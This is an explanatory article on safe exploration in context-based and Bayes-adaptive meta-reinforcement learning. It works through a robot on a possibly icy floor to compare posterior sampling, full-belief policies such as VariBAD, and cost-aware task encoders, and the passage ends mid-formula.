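# Safe exploration while inferring the task in context-based and Bayes-adaptive meta-reinforcement learning

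## Acting before the task is known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains on many related problems and learns to adapt quickly to a new one. Safe exploration also requires the agent to avoid causing serious damage while it is still finding out which problem it faces.

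This demand is hard to meet because the agent can often get information only by acting. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the setting with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in layout and appliances, and some of what the robot needs is hidden in drawers and cabinets. Learning from scratch in each new kitchen would take too long and might be dangerous, since the robot would act randomly at first. Practice in many training kitchens helps, but the robot still has to learn about a new kitchen by moving around in it, and a movement that was harmless in an earlier kitchen may do damage there.

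Suppose a robot has to take 10 steps on a floor that is dry with probability 0.8 and icy with probability 0.2, and it cannot see which. At each step it chooses one of three actions. Fast gives a reward of 1. The robot never slips on a dry floor when it goes fast, but on ice it slips with probability 0.5. Slow gives 0.4, never causes a slip, and reveals nothing about the floor. Probe, such as a tap with the foot, gives 0 and reveals the floor type with certainty, but on ice the robot slips with probability 0.1 while probing. Each slip adds 1 to a count kept separate from the reward. After a slip, the robot keeps the reward for that step and continues the episode.

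### Reward, cost and a budget

The usual model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$, which may itself be random. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions; in its simplest form it assigns to each state a probability for each action. The value function is the total reward to expect from a given state onward under the policy:

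$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A problem with a fixed number of steps can do without it, and the floor example sets $\gamma=1$. An optimal policy attains the highest possible value in every state, and its value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big].$$

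In words, the best total from here is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of wherever the action leads.

If the robot could see that its floor was dry, it would walk fast at every step, because fast earns the most reward and only the number of remaining steps changes as it walks. The value of the whole walk would be 10. If it could see that the floor was icy, the reward-maximizing policy and its value would be the same, because a slip does not reduce the reward. The robot would fall five times on average, but the value function would not reflect those falls.

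Hence the separate tally. A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a cost budget $d$ to the ordinary model. The problem is then to find, among the policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget, the one with the most reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le d.$$

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, write the condition with the opposite sign, so the constraint value must be at least zero. They call a policy feasible for a task if it meets this condition in that task.

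Under a budget, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose the robot on the icy floor can see the ice and has a budget of 0.25 expected slips. One fast step causes 0.5 slips in expectation, so the budget allows an average of half a fast step. The best policy therefore takes a single fast step with probability 0.5 and goes slowly otherwise. It earns $0.5\times 1+9.5\times 0.4=4.3$ in expectation, while an entirely slow walk earns 4. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a slightly more complex example, with three states and a limit of 0.2 on the expected average cost, in which the best policy puts some probability on the safe action in every state. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a robot well within its budget can still fall on a given day. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement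 Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) count this as a weakness, and there are stricter ways to define a cost limit.

### A family of tasks

The robot cannot see the ice, so it does not know which of two constrained MDPs it is in, the one with ice or the one without. Each MDP is a task, meaning a decision problem whose dynamics, rewards and costs are fixed but hidden from the agent. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) gives every task in the family a descriptor $z$, which is drawn from a prior $p(z)$ at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. In the floor example, $p(\text{icy})=0.2$.

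Tasks in a family normally share their states and actions but, as Beck and colleagues note, differ in rewards, dynamics and starting states. Using two tasks keeps the arithmetic simple, but a family can be much larger. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that friction coefficients and joint damping vary over continuous ranges, so a family of robots that differ only in friction has uncountably many members.

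Learning has two phases. During meta-training, the agent practises on one sampled task after another, usually in a simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of dexterous hand manipulation, where designers often draw the surface friction or joint damping from a uniform, log-uniform or truncated Gaussian distribution over a bounded interval. The prior is therefore largely the designer's choice and reflects their assumptions about which tasks are possible. At meta-test, the agent meets a new task, supposedly from the same distribution, without being given the task's descriptor.

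Ni and Kamgarpour allow the agent to violate the constraint freely during training in the simulator, where a robot that falls on simulated ice does no damage. On the real test task, their definition of safe exploration requires every policy the algorithm runs to be feasible for that task. Whether an agent explores safely therefore depends on the policies it runs at meta-test, regardless of how often it violated the constraint in training.

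Their algorithm moves from one policy to another as it gathers data on the new task. The agent that Li and colleagues train instead keeps all its learned parameters fixed at meta-test, and its actions change only because its record of the current task grows. The safety requirement applies to such an agent from the first step, when the record is empty and the agent has only its prior to act on.

Meta-reinforcement learning often gives the agent a free exploration period, some opening episodes whose rewards do not count towards its score. Beck and colleagues observe that such a period enables more risk-taking. That is sensible as long as only reward is at risk. If the agent can cause real harm, the period is not free, because a fall in the first episode can do as much damage as one in the last.

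### The belief as part of the state

What the agent has to go on is its context, the record of states, actions, rewards and costs in the current task so far. The belief $b_t(z)$ is the probability of task $z$ given that context. Before the first step it equals the prior. After that Bayes' rule revises it: if the agent takes action $a$ in physical state $x$ and observes an outcome $o$ (the next state, the reward and the cost), then

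$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{P_z(o\mid x,a)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}P_{z'}(o\mid x,a)\,b_t(z')}.$$

Each task gains or loses probability according to how probable the outcome was under it.

On the floor the belief is a single number, the probability $b$ of ice. A fast step without a slip has probability 1 on a dry floor and 0.5 on ice, so after one such step

$$b=\frac{0.2\times 0.5}{0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 0.111.$$

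A second clean fast step lowers $b$ to 0.059, and a third lowers it to 0.030. A slip cannot happen on a dry floor, so one slip raises $b$ straight to 1. Fast steps can therefore make the robot certain of ice only through a slip, which is the harm it is trying to avoid. Slow steps have the same outcome on both floors, so they leave $b$ at 0.2 however many the robot takes. A probe moves $b$ to 0 or 1 at once.

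The belief covers uncertainty about the task, but not the randomness that remains once the task is known. Rigter and colleagues illustrate the difference with an automated taxi. In the morning it doesn't know what the day's traffic will be, and it learns by driving, but the traffic lights remain a matter of chance however long it drives. Similarly, experience can settle whether there is ice, but each fast step on ice still has an even chance of ending in a slip.

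The information state, which much of the literature calls the hyperstate, is the physical state together with the belief, $(x,b)$. It retains everything in the context that bears on the decision, so some optimal policy depends only on the information state, as Li and colleagues note. They also note that the same physical state can be safer or less safe depending on the belief. For example, suppose two robots are upright on the same floor with seven steps to go, but one has just made three clean fast steps and the other three slow ones. A fast step slips with probability $0.5b$, which is 0.015 for the first robot and 0.1 for the second.

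Once the belief belongs to the state, the hidden task drops out of the formulation and what remains is an ordinary MDP over information states. This is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the construction to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959; Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, made it the subject of a dissertation on how to compute good policies for it; and the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues sets out the definition step by step. A transition has two parts. The probability of an outcome is its average over the tasks, weighted by the belief,

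$$P(o\mid x,b,a)=\sum_z b(z)\,P_z(o\mid x,a),$$

and Bayes' rule then determines the new belief $b'$ with no further randomness. A fast step, for instance, moves the robot from $b$ to 1 with probability $0.5b$ and otherwise to $0.5b/(1-0.5b)$. With $n$ steps left, and with $\bar r$ for the reward averaged over the belief, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V_n(x,b)=\max_a\Big[\bar r(x,b,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid x,b,a)\,V_{n-1}(x',b')\Big].$$

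The model's only distinctive feature is the $b'$ on the right. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains that an optimal planner accounts for future changes in its own belief as well as in the physical state. The planner therefore weighs what the agent will know after an action along with the action's other consequences. Adding a cost and a budget as before gives a constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP.

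Where any set of transition probabilities is possible, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues represent the belief by counts rather than by a list of probabilities over named tasks. The predicted probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is the count for that transition divided by the total for that state and action, and each observed transition adds one to its count. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) includes the whole history, rather than the belief, in the state. This is equivalent because the prior and the history together determine the belief.

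### Four policies for ten steps

The floor is small enough that every figure can be calculated by hand. The table compares four policies by expected reward, expected number of slips if the floor is icy, and expected number of slips averaged over the prior.

| Policy | Expected reward | Cost on ice | Cost averaged over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, then fast if dry and slow if icy | 7.92 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
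| Fast until the first slip, then slow | 9.04 | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Always fast | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The last column is always 0.2 times the column before it because no policy slips on a dry floor. The always-slow policy earns $10\times 0.4=4$. The always-fast policy earns $10\times 1=10$ on either floor and slips $10\times 0.5=5$ times on ice.

The policy that probes uses one step to do so, which leaves nine. It earns 9 on a dry floor and $9\times 0.4=3.6$ on ice, so its expected reward is $0.8\times 9+0.2\times 3.6=7.2+0.72=7.92$. It can slip only during the probe, with probability 0.1.

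A robot that goes fast until its first slip and slowly afterwards earns 10 on a dry floor, where it never slips. On ice, it always takes the first step fast, takes the second fast with probability 0.5, the third with probability 0.25 and so on, so the expected number of fast steps is $1+0.5+0.25+\dots+0.5^{9}\approx 1.998$. Each fast step earns 0.6 more than a slow one, so the expected reward is $4+0.6\times 1.998\approx 5.199$ on ice and $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 5.199\approx 9.04$ overall. The robot slips at most once, and on ice it avoids slipping only if all ten fast steps are clean, so its expected cost on ice is $1-0.5^{10}\approx 0.999$.

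The two policies in the middle of the table both learn about the floor and use what they learn, but on ice, probing incurs a cost of a tenth of a slip, while running until a slip incurs a cost of one full slip. Probing also earns 1.12 less reward. Whether the higher cost is acceptable depends on both the size of the budget and what the limit applies to. A budget of 0.2 allows the policy that runs until it slips if the limit applies to the average cost over the prior, but not if it applies to the cost on the icy floor.

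### When information pays

An optimal agent in a Bayes-adaptive MDP reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as" doing so raises the expected return within the time available (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019, *VariBAD*). Duff and Barto give the example of a person who has two biased coins and twenty flips to divide between them, and who wants as many heads as possible. Knowing which coin is better matters to this person only because it can bring more heads in the remaining flips, and they will sometimes flip the coin that looks worse in case it is actually better.

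If reward is the only criterion, the Bayes-adaptive optimal policy in the floor example always chooses fast. Fast earns the most on both floors, so a probe would use up a step without changing the choice of action. Bayes-adaptive optimality therefore doesn't make the robot cautious on ice unless the designer gives slips some weight.

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every slip, as *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* does so that an algorithm that ignores constraints can compete. On ice, a fast step is now worth $1-0.5\lambda$ and a slow one 0.4. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1.2, fast is still the better action on either floor, so knowing the floor has no value. Above 1.2, the right action depends on the floor, so knowing it becomes valuable. Among the four policies in the table, running until the first slip does best for $\lambda$ between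 1.2 and about 6.2, and probing does best from there up to 196. Above 196, the penalty for even the probe's 0.02 slips outweighs the benefit of identifying the floor, and the robot should go slowly throughout without finding out which floor it is on.

The time remaining matters as much as the penalty for slipping. Zintgraf and colleagues note that the value of an information-seeking action depends heavily on how much time the agent has left. With a penalty of 10 per slip and $n$ steps to go, probing and then choosing is worth $0.88(n-1)-0.2$, because once the agent knows the floor, each step earns $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.4=0.88$ on average. Taking only slow steps is worth $0.4n$. With two steps left, probing is worse, at 0.68 against 0.8. It is better with three steps left, at 1.56 against 1.2, and with ten, at 7.72 against 4.

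An agent that plans without $b'$ can remain cautious permanently because it has no plan for learning. A well-known shortcut replaces the belief by its average, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, acts, updates and repeats. Duff and Barto explain that this method does not trade off immediate gain against information, so it may never collect the data that would correct it, a defect others had noticed as early as 1965. In the same example, a fast step on the average floor slips with probability 0.1 and is worth $1-0.1\times 10=0$, a probe is worth $-0.2$, and a slow step is worth 0.4. The robot therefore goes slowly, but a slow step reveals nothing, so the belief stays at 0.2 and the robot makes the same choice again. Even on a dry floor, it goes slowly for all ten steps and earns 4, when a single probe would have given it a four-in-five chance of earning 9.

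Even a good plan earns less reward when the task is unknown. A robot that could see the floor would go fast when it was dry and slowly when it was icy, earning $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 4=8.8$ on average. The policy that probes earns 7.92, and the difference of 0.88 is the average reward from one informed step. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, early on, the Bayes-optimal policy typically has a lower value than the optimal policy for the known task, because it must explore first.

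The robot's Bayes-adaptive MDP is unusual in that it is easy to solve exactly, because the belief is one number and the walk is short. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that in the version with counts, each step can lead to any of $|S|$ physical states, and each state produces different counts, so $t$ steps can reach $|S|^t$ information states. With ten physical states, ten steps can reach ten billion information states. Bellman called this growth the problem of the expanding grid. Methods such as PEARL and VariBAD therefore train a neural network, the encoder, to turn the context into an approximate belief, and safe meta-reinforcement learning mostly relies on that approximation. For example, Li and colleagues prove their safety results for the exact belief but run their simulated robot on an encoder's output.

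## Inferring the task from experience: one guess or a full belief

In the floor example, Bayes' rule updates the belief with one line of arithmetic. In larger problems an encoder has to approximate that update, usually with a probability distribution over a latent variable $z$, a short vector that stands for the hidden task. The agent can then draw a single $z$ and act as if it were the true task, as PEARL does, or give the whole distribution to its policy, as VariBAD does. RL², an older method, computes no explicit distribution. Most later encoders derive from these three methods, which date from 2016 to 2019. All three were designed to maximize reward with no cost limit.

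### PEARL: one guess, held for an episode

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, treat the context as a set of transitions $c_n=(s_n,a_n,r_n,s'_n)$. Since each task is an MDP, the order of the transitions carries no information about which task it is, and the encoder ignores it. A network takes one transition at a time and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over $z$. The encoder then multiplies these Gaussians together:

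$$q_\phi(z\mid c_{1:N})\;\propto\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal N\big(z;\,\mu_\phi(c_n),\,\sigma^2_\phi(c_n)\big).$$

The product is again a Gaussian. Its precision (one divided by its variance) is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average of their means. Suppose that in the floor example $z$ is a single number, with $-1$ meaning dry and $+1$ meaning ice. A clean fast step is weak evidence of a dry floor, so its factor might have mean $-1$ and variance 4. Three such steps give a mean of $-1$ and a variance of 1.33. A slip is conclusive, so its factor might have mean $+1$ and variance 0.01, and including it moves the overall mean to 0.985. A slow step should have a factor with such a large variance that it changes almost nothing. These values have to be learned in training, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that they agree with Bayes' rule.

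The training signal comes from the critic, a network $Q(s,a,z)$ that predicts the future reward after an action. The algorithm samples $z$ from the encoder, gives it to the critic, and measures the error

$$\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a,z)-(r+\bar V(s',\bar z))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar V$ is a separate copy of the value estimate that serves as a target, and the bar on $z$ means that no gradient passes through it there. The gradient of the error does pass through the $z$ inside $Q$ and back into the encoder, so the encoder learns to put into $z$ whatever helps to predict reward. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training the encoder to raise the policy's return or to reconstruct states and rewards.

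The encoder's loss has a second term, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so this term penalizes any departure from a standard Gaussian. Encoding a piece of information about the task therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the critic's error by more than it increases the penalty.

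At the start of meta-test the context is empty, so the agent draws its first $z$ from the standard Gaussian. It follows the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ for a whole episode, adds the new transitions to the context, and draws again from the updated distribution. This is posterior sampling with a learned posterior. Holding $z$ fixed for the episode lets the agent test a hypothesis that takes many steps to check. If it drew a new $z$ at every step, it might keep changing its destination and turn back before reaching any of them.

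Rakelly and colleagues tested this with a simulated point robot that had to find a goal on the edge of a semicircle and received a reward only near the goal. PEARL started to adapt after five episodes on average. A variant whose encoder returned a single point instead of a distribution could not solve the problem. On six simulated locomotion benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training samples than earlier methods. However, the final returns on those benchmarks were measured after two episodes had already been added to the context. This is a fair measure of how well the agent adapts, but it leaves out the first two episodes, when the agent knows least about the task and is most likely to do damage.

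### VariBAD: the whole belief at every step

Zintgraf and colleagues use a recurrent network as the encoder, which carries a hidden state from step to step. At each step it takes in the latest state, action and reward and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over $z$. The policy receives these numbers together with the physical state, so it acts on an approximation of the information state rather than on a single value of $z$.

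The encoder trains together with a decoder, a second network that predicts what happens in a task given $z$. Ideally the two would maximize the probability they assign to each observed trajectory, but computing that probability means averaging over every possible $z$. They maximize the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that never exceeds the log of that probability. With $\tau_{:t}$ for the context after $t$ steps and $H$ for the last step, it is

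$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t=\mathbb E_{q_\phi(z\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H}\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q_\phi(z\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

For the first term, the algorithm draws $z$ from the belief after $t$ steps and scores the decoder's predictions over the entire trajectory by summing $\log p_\theta(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,z)$ and $\log p_\theta(r_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},z)$ over all steps. The encoder receives only the first $t$ steps, but the decoder must also predict the later ones, which is possible because the training trajectories are complete. To support a prediction of the seventh step, the encoder has to store something closer to the probability of ice, whereas if it had to reconstruct only the past, it could just store that the third step was clean.

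The second term keeps the new belief close to the previous one, which acts as the prior, much as in Bayes' rule. The first belief is a standard Gaussian. Training uses the bound at many values of $t$, so the encoder learns from short contexts as well as long ones.

Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually did not need to pass the policy's gradients back into the encoder, so in their experiments the encoder learned from prediction alone and the policy learned from reward. At meta-test, they discarded the decoder and kept all parameters fixed.

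They compared the two ways of using a belief in a small grid where the agent had to find a hidden goal in episodes of 15 steps. Posterior sampling repeatedly picked a possible goal cell and took the shortest route to it, often crossing cells it had already ruled out. It needed six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal, whereas an exact Bayes-optimal agent did so from the second episode and VariBAD from the third. In the longer journal version, Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021) report that VariBAD fully solved two of the three tasks in ML1, part of the Meta-World benchmark.

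### RL²: memory without an explicit belief

*RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a single recurrent network both to infer the task and to choose actions. At each step, the network takes in the current state, the last action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode, and it outputs the next action. Its hidden state persists across episodes in the same task and resets when a new task begins. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes in a task, which favours any memory that helps to identify the task. If the network forms a belief about the task, that belief exists only in the hidden state.

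Much of their evidence comes from bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown chances of giving a reward. With 50 arms and 10 choices, RL² collected 6.8 rewards on average, posterior sampling 5.2 and random choice 5.1. With 500 choices, RL² collected 438.9, posterior sampling 427.2 and an approximation of the Gittins index 463.7. The Gittins index is a rule that is Bayes-optimal for an unlimited series of choices with discounted rewards. The same network matched the Gittins approximation when trained to imitate it, so memory was apparently not what limited RL².

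Posterior sampling does worst when the agent has had little time to learn. On random MDPs with ten states, it earned 138.1 over ten episodes against 156.2 for RL², but over 100 episodes it was slightly ahead, at 1,939.5 against 1,913.7.

RL² is harder to supervise because it has no explicit belief. A designer cannot read a probability of ice from the network or pass one to a separate cost critic or safety filter. Agents that process long histories with a transformer have the same drawback.

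### Newer encoders and stored data

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* calls PEARL a landmark and a frequently used benchmark. Much of the recent work on task inference has moved to offline meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on stored data from many tasks without acting in them. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024) point out that context-based methods then suffer from a distribution mismatch, because the contexts in the dataset came from other policies and the agent's own behaviour at meta-test produces different ones.

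The mismatch can be dangerous. Suppose the stored data for each floor come from a robot already trained for that floor, so the dry data contain mostly fast steps and the icy data mostly slow ones. An encoder can tell the floors apart by the robot's speed alone, without using the slips. At meta-test, a robot that goes fast on ice fills its context with fast steps, and the encoder wrongly infers that the floor is dry. If the robot goes slowly on a dry floor, the encoder wrongly infers ice, and the robot stays slow.

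Several papers from 2026 try to make the latent variable depend more on the task and less on who collected the data. In *Contextual Latent World Models for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues train the context encoder jointly with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will evolve. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* combines an information-theoretic training objective with a transformer-based world model. *Improving Generalization in Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Cross-task Contexts* clusters the contexts of the training tasks to use what the tasks have in common.

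Another change is to allow the belief a more flexible shape. A Gaussian has one peak, so it fits poorly when the evidence has ruled out the middle of a range but not the ends. It is enough for the floor example, because the networks also learn what each region of the latent space means. If they treat every $z$ above 0.84 as ice, a standard Gaussian gives ice its prior probability of 0.2. Larger families of tasks may be harder to fit in this way. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the distribution of tasks with a chain of invertible transformations, which can bend a simple distribution into a more complicated one.

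The stated aim of this work is to improve adaptation and generalization. A more accurate belief should also help with safety, but only if the agent uses it. Posterior sampling discards most of that belief when choosing actions.

### Caution that fits only the guess

The case against posterior sampling when costs matter rests on four premises:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one task from its belief and follows the best policy for that task.
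2. That policy meets the cost budget in the task drawn, but nothing limits its cost in any other task.
3. While the agent is uncertain, the task it draws is often not the true one.
4. The best policy for a known task never gives up reward for information about which task it is in, because in that task there is nothing left to find out.

The agent is therefore as cautious as the true task requires only when its guess is right, and it will not choose a safe action in order to improve that guess.

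The first premise is the textbook definition of posterior sampling, and PEARL fits it only roughly. If two tasks produce overlapping values of $z$ in training, the critic averages over both tasks, and the policy may hedge a little. But that average is weighted by how often each task produced that $z$ in training, when the context already held data from the task. On the first step of a new task, the agent samples $z$ from the prior, and the sample does not indicate how uncertain the agent is.

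Suppose the budget in the floor example is zero, so the best policy is to always go fast on a dry floor and always go slow on ice. Each policy meets the budget on the floor it is meant for. The robot draws dry with probability 0.8 and ice with probability 0.2, whatever the floor really is, so its expected reward in the first episode is $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 4=8.8$. If the floor is icy, it slips $0.8\times 5=4$ times in expectation. Averaged over the prior, this is $0.2\times 4=0.8$ slips, which exceeds the budget.

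A robot that could see whether the floor was icy would also earn 8.8 on average, but it would never slip. The average reward is the same because the guessing robot guesses ice exactly as often as floors are icy. The harm comes from wrong guesses. With probability 0.16, the robot guesses dry on an icy floor and falls five times on average. With the same probability, it guesses ice on a dry floor and loses 6 in reward without being any safer.

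Further episodes do not help much. A robot that guesses ice moves slowly and learns nothing, so it draws its next guess from the same belief. On an icy floor, it keeps drawing until it draws dry, then runs at full speed for a whole episode and almost certainly discovers the ice by falling. Over a long series of episodes on ice, it slips about five times in total before it knows the floor is icy. It never probes, because a probe yields less reward than a fast step on a known dry floor and less than a slow step on known ice.

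One obvious fix is to update the belief and redraw the task at every step. The robot then slips at most once, because after the first slip the belief in ice is 1, so every later draw is ice and the robot goes slowly from then on.

| Policy | Expected reward | Cost on ice | Cost averaged over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess per episode | 8.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| One guess per step | 8.8 | 0.998 | 0.2 |
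| Fast until the first slip, then slow | 9.04 | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Probe, then fast if dry and slow if icy | 7.92 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Redrawing leaves the expected reward at exactly 8.8. Before each step, the robot's belief in ice averages 0.2 over all possible histories, so it draws ice a fifth of the time and earns 0.88 per step on average. The cost on ice falls from 4 to about 1.

Holding one guess for the episode earns less reward than running until the first slip and incurs four times the cost. Redrawing the guess removes the difference in cost but still earns less reward, because the robot sometimes goes slowly on a floor that is probably dry and learns nothing. Redrawing also gives up sustained exploration, which is why Rakelly and colleagues hold $z$ fixed. This doesn't matter on the floor, where one step can settle whether it is dry, but it would in a task where the agent had to travel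 some distance to learn anything.

Redrawing doesn't change the fourth premise. The robot still never probes, and probing is the only policy in the table that identifies the ice at a cost well below one slip. A policy that receives the full belief can learn to probe at $b=0.2$ and choose a speed afterwards, but it will do so only if its objective or cost limit makes slips matter. Otherwise it always goes fast and slips five times on ice, more than either form of posterior sampling.

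### Costs have to reach the encoder

A belief can only reflect the evidence that goes into it. The context in PEARL and VariBAD holds states, actions and rewards, and RL² adds only a flag for the end of an episode. On the floor, a slip does not reduce the reward. If it does not change the recorded state either, a fast step on ice produces the same context as a fast step on a dry floor. The exact belief given that context then stays at 0.2 through any number of falls, and the agent cannot follow even the crude policy of slowing down after the first slip.

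Some hazards do show up in the state or reward. A robot that falls over usually ends up in a different physical state, and a designer can put the information into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each slip. But tasks can also differ only in what counts as a violation. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, by Xue, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example in which one task forbids speeds above 1.0 and another forbids only speeds above 2.0. An agent moving at 1.5 may get the same states and rewards in both tasks, in which case it can learn which rule applies only from the cost signal.

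Adding the cost to the context is necessary but doesn't ensure that the encoder will use it. PEARL's encoder learns from a critic that predicts reward, and each action earns the same reward on a dry floor as on an icy one. Separating the floors therefore increases the KL penalty without reducing the critic's error. If the encoder maps dry floors to a Gaussian with mean $-1$ and icy ones to a Gaussian with mean $+1$, each with standard deviation 0.5, the divergence from the standard Gaussian is about 0.82 for either floor, compared with zero if it maps both to the standard Gaussian. The loss is therefore lowest when the encoder merges the two floors, even when its input includes every slip.

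VariBAD has the same gap if its decoder predicts only states and rewards. The remedy is to train the encoder on cost as well. A VariBAD decoder could also predict each step's cost $c_{i+1}$, which would add a term $\log p_\theta(c_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},z)$ to the ELBO. A PEARL encoder could receive gradients from a cost critic as well as from the reward critic. In the floor example, either change would give the encoder a training incentive to distinguish the two tasks.

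Xue and colleagues use cost both as an input to the encoder and as a prediction target. Because costs are sparse and a short stretch of experience may contain none, their system works on whole trajectories. One network encodes the steps with no cost, another encodes the steps with a cost, and the average of all the outputs is the task representation. Decoders predict the next state, the reward and the cost from this representation. They report that the full system met its constraints in more than twice as many tasks as earlier methods based on the same kind of transformer.

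That result does not show that an agent can explore safely, because the system receives expert trajectories from the task it has to perform, which an exploring agent does not have. An expert on ice, for example, would move slowly, and its speed would reveal that the floor is slippery without any slips.

The average also loses the amount of evidence, which such an agent needs. One clean fast step and ten clean fast steps have the same average, but the exact belief in ice is 0.111 after one and about 0.0002 after ten. PEARL's product of Gaussians can represent this difference because its variance shrinks as evidence accumulates.

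Another way to keep tasks apart is a contrastive loss, which compares pieces of experience directly. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to help a flying robot's encoder distinguish between payloads, and *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* sets out a common form of it. For a piece of experience with embedding $z_i$, let $z_i^+$ be the embedding of another piece from the same task and $z_j^-$ the embeddings of pieces from other tasks. The loss is

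$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j^-)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. Take one example from another task, a temperature of 1, and a similarity of 1 between pieces from the same task. If the encoder merges the two floors, the similarity across floors is also 1 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If it separates them so that this similarity falls to $-1$, the loss falls to 0.13. Under this loss, unlike PEARL's, merging the floors is expensive.

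What the encoder learns depends on the choice of examples. If the icy examples contain slow steps and the dry ones fast steps, the encoder can again separate the floors by speed. Relabelling costs can prevent this. A cost model trained on one task predicts the cost that a step recorded in another task would have had in the first. The designer can then pair two copies of a step that have the same state, action and reward but different costs, so that the encoder can separate them only by using the cost.

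The components for this are present in *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which addresses cost-aware task inference from stored data. For each training task, its published code first trains a cost model and a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that can generate data resembling its training data. The code then trains the context encoder before training the policy that the tasks share. The stored data come from constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that trains a policy under a cost limit. The code also trains the encoders of two earlier methods, FOCAL and CORRO, for comparison.

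Guan and colleagues train on only three tasks per environment, or two in CheetahWalk. An encoder can do well on so few tasks by learning to recognize each one, which is much easier than judging how dangerous an unfamiliar task is. Their code includes a separate test on unseen tasks for environments such as CheetahVel, which is closer to what a robot on a new floor would face.

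## What a cost limit means when the task is uncertain

A limit of one slip on average is clear for a robot that can see its floor, because the average is only over chance at each step. If the floor is hidden, the average could also cover the kinds of floor the robot might be on, and the designer has to decide whether it does, even with a perfect encoder. The most common definition does average over floors, so a robot limited to one slip may go fast on ice for all ten steps, as long as the average over all floors stays within the limit.

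### Averaging over the prior

Let $V_r^z(\pi)$ and $V_c^z(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in task $z$, where the policy may use everything in the context. The constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP is the problem

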